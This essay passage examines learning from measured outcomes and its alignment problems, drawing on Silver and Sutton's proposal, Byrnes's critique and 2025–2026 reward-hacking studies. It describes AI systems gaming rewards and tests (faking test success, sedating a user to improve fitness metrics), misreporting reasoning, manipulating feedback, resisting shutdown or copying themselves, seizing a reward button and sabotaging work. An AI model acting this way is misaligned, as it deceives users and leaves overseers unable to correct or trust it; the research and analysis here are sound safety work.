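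One such idea was a change to the training of NanoChat, a small language model. The predictor forecast an improvement, but the change made the model worse. Even so, the change's share of the proposals for NanoChat grew from 30% to 79%.

Lin and colleagues limited this by pausing three times to run real experiments on some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the predictor's prompt. After the first check, the share of NanoChat proposals with the bad idea fell to 8%. The predictor's accuracy stayed at 61% or above, including in a longer run with a fourth check. With 200 real experiments in all, the trained model's proposals for one major type of language model lowered prediction error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. The average reduction was only 10.8 when they picked current proposals to check at random, so real tests were more useful when they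 targeted the highly rated proposals that training was about to reinforce.

Still, 39% of the method's proposals for that type of model made the model worse. The average gain was useful despite these errors, which the researchers could measure because they had results from the real runs.

### When simulated feedback is empirical

A simulated result is evidence about the world only to the extent that the simulator depends on facts about the world. One test is whether the result would have changed if the relevant fact had been different. *RESET* measured the real table's height with a depth camera, so a lower table would have led to a lower simulated one, but it never measured the apple's mass, so a heavier apple would have made no difference. Feedback from that simulator is therefore empirical about the apple's position but not its mass.

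A simulator can still surprise its designers by computing consequences they hadn't worked out. But unless someone has checked those consequences against reality, they show only what follows from the designers' assumptions.

Simulation can therefore bring back the inherited blind spots that outcomes are meant to correct. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium caused most of them. In simulated patients built from 1980 textbooks, antibiotics would have had no effect on ulcers. An AI could have treated millions of these patients and only become more confident that antibiotics were useless. Randomising the patients' stress and acid levels wouldn't have helped, because no designer would have included the bacterium.

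A policy can also exploit a mistake in how the simulator measures success. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to lift a carton and leave it upright. A program that knocked the carton flat scored 100% on a loosely worded success test. The simulated physics was correct, so improving it would not have caught the error. The researchers prevented this exploit by basing the test on the final state of the real demonstration and having a person confirm it.

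Periodic real trials can reveal both kinds of error, and a good simulator reduces how many of them a developer needs. The developer can run the same attempts in both settings, measure the average difference and use it to correct a much larger simulated sample:

real success ≈ simulated success + average of (real − simulated) on matched attempts

Without a simulator, a developer needs about 384 real trials to estimate a success rate of around 50% to within 5 percentage points. If simulation and reality disagree on one attempt in ten, with errors equally common in both directions, about 154 matched trials are enough. If they disagree on half the attempts, the developer needs about 768 matched trials and would do better without the simulator. In Hickok's tests, simulation and reality agreed on between 56% and 91% of attempts, depending on the policy, so a simulator that saves many trials for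 one policy may save none for another.

The correction also goes out of date as training changes the policy, so the developer has to keep repeating the real trials. This is practical for a robot that takes five minutes to pack a box, but much harder for a simulator that predicts whether a treatment will prevent a heart attack in 20 years, because the first real check takes 20 years.

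## Who sets the goal when the world supplies the reward

Even when we can measure what an action did, someone still has to judge whether it was worth doing. Suppose a hospital could find out immediately and for free whether a treatment would prevent a heart attack 20 years from now. Its patients would still have to decide whether that benefit was worth two decades of muscle pain.

The fitness assistant in Silver and Sutton's proposal has the same limit. It switched from runs to walks when the worn-out user complained. Only the weights on heart rate, sleep and steps had changed, and no wearable device could have supplied those weights. The user's tiredness was also an outcome, but only the user can say how much tiredness to accept for a healthier heart.

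### Gaming an accurate reward

After the complaint, the reward was 0.2 for each beat per minute off the user's resting heart rate, 1.0 for each extra hour of sleep and 0.2 for each extra thousand steps a day. Suppose the assistant now finds another plan. The user gets a prescription for beta blockers, which slow the heart, takes a sedating antihistamine at bedtime and paces around the living room while watching television. With invented but plausible effects, the two plans compare like this:

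| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning walks | 2 lower (0.4) | 0.5 hours more (0.5) | 3,000 more (0.6) | 1.5 |
| Pills and pacing | 12 lower (2.4) | 1 hour more (1.0) | 4,000 more (0.8) | 4.2 |

In this clear case of reward hacking, every reading is accurate, but the user is hardly any fitter and may find exercise harder because beta blockers limit how fast the heart can beat.

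Resting heart rate looked like a good measure because, among people who aren't trying to raise a score, a low one often comes from exercise. An agent that searches for any way to lower it will also find ways that don't involve exercise, such as pills. The developer could add a treadmill test to detect the pills, but the agent might then score highest by having the user train through a knee injury, because the reward doesn't account for injuries.

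An agent can also fool the instrument that measures its success. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that an assistant rewarded for a user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. He also gives a real example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent collected points by spinning in circles instead of following the course.

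### Silver and Sutton's case for safety

Silver and Sutton accept that their approach increases some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they expect learning from experience to make AI safer in some ways.

Silver and Sutton argue mainly that people can correct a bad reward. They use the thought experiment of an AI told to maximise paperclips. If the reward responds to signs of human concern, it can change long before the AI uses up the earth's resources making them. People similarly set goals for one another and revise them after seeing someone game the system. Silver and Sutton add that, as with people, perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

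This works well against harm that is visible, gradual and reversible. If the antihistamine leaves the user groggy, the user will complain and the weights will change. It helps less with the beta blockers, because a user who sees a resting heart rate of 55 may be pleased and not complain.

Silver and Sutton also argue that a learning agent can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system may not. It could even notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. But noticing distress only gives the agent information. If its reward penalises visible distress, it can increase its reward by doing less harm or by hiding the harm from people.

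Finally, they point out that physical trials, such as those for a new drug designed by AI, take time, which may slow down an AI that is improving itself. This limits progress in medicine but much less in mathematics and software, where feedback can take seconds. Developers are also trying to reduce the delay with simulators, including at Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, which the British government investor Sovereign AI (2026) is backing. Slow outcomes also delay corrections. If a badly chosen reward causes harm that takes five years to appear, people may not know for five years that they need to change it.

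### Byrnes's critique

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but disagrees that they have a workable way to control such agents.

Byrnes starts with how developers deal with reward hacking now. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems.

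He argues that the method stops working once an agent plans well enough to take its developers into account. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent pursuing a goal its developers don't want can expect them to switch it off or change its reward, and choose a plan that would survive this. It might behave well while they are watching, or copy itself to another computer.

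Learning from mistakes doesn't fully solve this, because an agent uses its value function's estimates to judge a new plan before trying it. If the plan turns out badly, the reward corrects those estimates afterwards. That is soon enough for a bad exercise routine but too late for a plan to escape or to edit the reward itself. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. Taking it would feel very rewarding, but they judge the plan by what they value now, and some take medication that blocks the drug's effect so it can't change their minds.

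Byrnes also sees no reason to expect such an agent to care about people. If you watch a stranger queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but you will join the queue only if you already want some. An agent can learn what upsets people without wanting to avoid upsetting them. Most people have social drives that make them care, and language models imitate text by people who have those drives. An agent trained from scratch on heart rates and step counts would have neither those drives nor that text to imitate. He thinks a reward that produces real concern for people probably exists, since something in the human brain does this, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

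### How an agent could influence its own correction

The fitness example shows why an assistant might try to influence a user's feedback. Under the original weights, the runs scored 1.8 a month and the walks 1.55. If the user complains, the weights will change and the assistant will have to recommend walks. An assistant that judges the future by its present weights would count the complaint as a loss of 0.25 a month. It could prevent the complaint by telling the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress.

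Changing what the assistant maximises doesn't remove its incentive to influence the user. If it maximises reward under the user's future weights, it gains by steering the user towards weights that are easy to score well on. If it maximises the user's satisfaction, it gains from anything that produces good ratings, including the flattery that chatbots have already learned. Byrnes adds that a sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to give positive feedback.

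Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, had already studied agents that learn their reward while pursuing it. They showed that such an agent may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. They call a process unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. In symbols, for any two policies π and π′:

E[R | π] = E[R | π′]

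R is the reward function the process ends up with. What the agent learns can still vary from case to case, but its behaviour can't shift the average.

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether a user cares about sleep or steps, and each is equally likely. It would get a reward of 3 for pursuing steps or 1 for pursuing sleep. Asking a neutral question gives an average reward of 2. Asking a leading question that gets the answer "steps" 90% of the time raises the average to 2.8, so the assistant will ask the leading question.

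Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter property, calling a process uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, such as what the user already wanted. The answer to the leading question would then be worthless as evidence, because the user would probably have said "steps" either way. If pursuing the wrong goal earns nothing, the assistant's best option after asking that question would be to pursue steps, which would be right half the time and earn 1.5 on average. So it would prefer the neutral question, which still gives 2.

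They prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Building one is difficult because it requires an accurate model of how questions affect answers, and it assumes that the user had a preference before anyone asked. Many people, for example, have never considered how much sleep they would trade for a thousand steps. Silver and Sutton don't specify a process with either property.

Byrnes discusses a partial remedy called MONA, from Google DeepMind. Developers reward each action only for its short-term results and for how promising an overseer thinks it is as a step towards a longer-term goal. The agent then gains nothing from a long scheme to win over the overseer. But the overseer judges each action before its long-term results are known, so the agent can't learn a long-term strategy that the overseer undervalues. MONA therefore gives up much of what Silver and Sutton hoped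 to gain from experience.

In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that these problems will get worse because developers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. That argument doesn't quite fit Silver and Sutton's scheme, in which a neural network could take the user's request into account when computing the reward. Such a network might well understand that "improve my fitness" doesn't mean "sedate me". But it would still make mistakes, and the agent would be searching for plans that the network overrates.

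### Replies to Byrnes

One reader replied that reward hacking might limit what AI can do before it becomes dangerous. If agents keep producing research papers that look good but are wrong, developers will have to solve the problem to make progress at all.

Byrnes answered that developers could get useful work from an agent without solving it. They could give people a reward button and tell them to press it only after they were sure that a project had worked. An owner can check that a billion dollars has arrived in a bank account without understanding how the agent earned it. The reader objected that waiting for people to check results would destroy much of the value of automation. This objection is fair for work with many small steps, but less so for a project with one clear result.

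With the button, the reward depends on outcomes, but a person still decides which outcomes count. Byrnes doesn't think this makes a powerful agent safe, because the agent might eventually seize the button or threaten its owner. He also thinks the button would fail for AI safety research, where a wrong argument can convince experts and they couldn't find the mistake by checking a bank balance.

The incentive Byrnes describes follows from how these agents choose actions, and Silver and Sutton's essay doesn't answer it in detail. His prediction that the agents would be ruthless is less certain. It concerns agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, whereas most systems now trained on outcomes, including many robots, start with a model pretrained on human data. How much of that human influence survives further training is partly an empirical question.

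### Models that learn to cheat on tests

Anthropic published a worrying result in 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through additional training documents. It then trained them by reinforcement learning in coding environments it used for its own models. One way to cheat was to make a program exit with the success code before the tests had run.

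Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that these models sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The last may work because the model no longer learns that it is doing something forbidden.

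Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most settings. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Among the runs that relied on training documents alone, the most affected averaged 12.8% across the misbehaviour tests. Most of this came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time in that run and 39% in a second run of the same model.

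They also found that with a higher penalty for drifting from the starting model, a model more often cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Developers who read that reasoning to catch cheating could miss these cases.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their two models no information about cheating, but both discovered it fairly easily. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no wider misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests. This was still true when the researchers told them during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model, which should have strengthened any link between cheating and wider misbehaviour.

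These studies show fairly convincingly that models will learn to cheat when an automatic check allows it. Whether cheating leads to sabotage seems to depend on details that researchers don't yet understand. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that training documents about cheating may lead a model to associate it with a malicious character. They also acknowledge that the training they used may have been too weak or too narrow.

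### Models that side with the grader

A model can get high rewards honestly and still have learned the wrong goal. A model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards will behave just like one that wants to help, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

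The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fake articles, memos and papers. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then compared how the copies behaved:

gap = rate(grader wants X, leadership wants Y) − rate(grader wants Y, leadership wants X)

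Both rates measure how often the model shows behaviour X. A positive gap between them means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents had to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preferences might act as if everyone shared them.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only with that tool.

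| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader wanted results | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted results had little effect on the late version, which had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time, even though, according to its documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

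Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 kinds of task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was uncertain on some tasks, and all this evidence comes from one training run.

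The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. A version of GPT-OSS-120B whose training had rewarded cheating had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The method was less successful with a model that the team had trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks.

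The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), includes a case without any special training documents. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 when a stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers.

Training can spread a habit like this without rewarding it directly. Evolutionary biologists describe the process with the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

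change in average z = Cov(w, z)

Here z records whether an attempt shows the habit, and w is the factor by which training changes that attempt's probability. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of attempts, and those attempts tend to score well. If training makes them 1.5 times as likely, the share rises to 15%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial policy. Traits spread when they correlated with reward, even though the reward never depended on them. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread.

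More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards is useful on every kind of task, while a trick that works on one kind is reinforced only there. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to show that when training is varied enough, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts very rare. This is awkward for Silver and Sutton, who want agents to learn from many kinds of reward.

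Replacing raters with measurements doesn't remove the grader. Someone still has to build the sensor or program that turns an outcome into a number. A model that has learned to satisfy that grader will serve the user only while the number agrees with what the user wants. Ordinary safety training may not fix this, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the training rewards will look well behaved. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such models are harder to correct. It considers the case for this strongest when a model pleases its overseers now so that it can do something else later.

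### Dividing the work between outcomes and people

Measured outcomes are good evidence about facts and skills, such as whether a plan lowers someone's heart rate. People have to supply the aims and limits. Developers could combine the two in several ways:

| Arrangement | What outcomes do | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable reward | Provide the readings | Change the weights after seeing results | The agent may influence the feedback |
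| Penalties | Earn reward | Judge the agent's conduct and deduct points | A large gain can outweigh a penalty |
| Fixed limits | Rank the permitted plans | Rule out some plans in advance | Rules miss harms that nobody foresaw |
| Approval after results | Show whether a project worked | Decide whether to give the reward | People may approve a convincing failure |
| Separate predictions | Train a model of what each plan would do | Choose among the predicted results | People can't weigh effects that the model omits |

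Penalties are easy to add, and they worked for the mathematics tutors that kept giving away answers, but they have to be large enough. The pills and pacing earned 2.7 more than the walks, so if reviewers notice the pills only 30% of the time, the penalty must exceed 2.7 / 0.3, or 9, to make the walks the better choice. A strict rule against recommending medication would avoid this calculation, but an agent could still break it unnoticed or find another shortcut.

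Separating prediction from choice seems the most promising approach for important decisions. The fitness assistant would learn from outcomes how runs, walks and pills affect the body. The user would see that the pills lower heart rate without improving stamina, and would choose the walks. The predictor is trained for accuracy, so it isn't rewarded for pleasing the user. A developer would have to keep it that way, because also rewarding the predictor based on the user's choice would create an incentive for skewed forecasts.

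The user's choice is still a prejudgement, though a better-informed one. Asking the user is also impractical when an agent makes thousands of small decisions a day. The developer would need a model to stand in for the user, and the agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as it could with any other reward model.

Limits that people set on an AI can also reintroduce human blind spots. If doctors in 1980 had barred an AI from giving antibiotics to ulcer patients, it could never have discovered that they worked. One compromise would have been to let the AI propose a small trial for a review board to approve or reject. This would have protected patients from reckless experiments, but the trial would have gone ahead only if the board was willing to test an idea it doubted.

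### Unmeasured outcomes and disagreement

Anything the reward leaves out has a weight of zero. If an extra evening walk adds 0.01 to the fitness assistant's reward, the assistant will recommend it even if the user has to miss dinner with friends. The user can at least object, but a partner who is also woken by the 5 a.m. alarm has no tracker and can't adjust the weights. An agent will often affect people who don't use it, and some of them may not know it exists.

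Asking more people helps find missing outcomes, but it also reveals disagreements that no measurement can settle. Suppose four housemates share a thermostat. Three want 18°C and one wants 23°C. Minimising their total distance from the temperatures they want gives 18°C. Minimising the total squared distance, which counts large discomforts more heavily, gives 19.25°C. Making the least satisfied housemate as comfortable as possible gives 20.5°C. An agent with an accurate thermometer could learn to hold any of these temperatures perfectly.

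A developer can give each user a fitness assistant with its own weights, but many people share the same climate, power grid or hospital waiting list. For these, someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. Averaging everyone's satisfaction ratings is one such decision, and the people who lose by it may have had no say in it.
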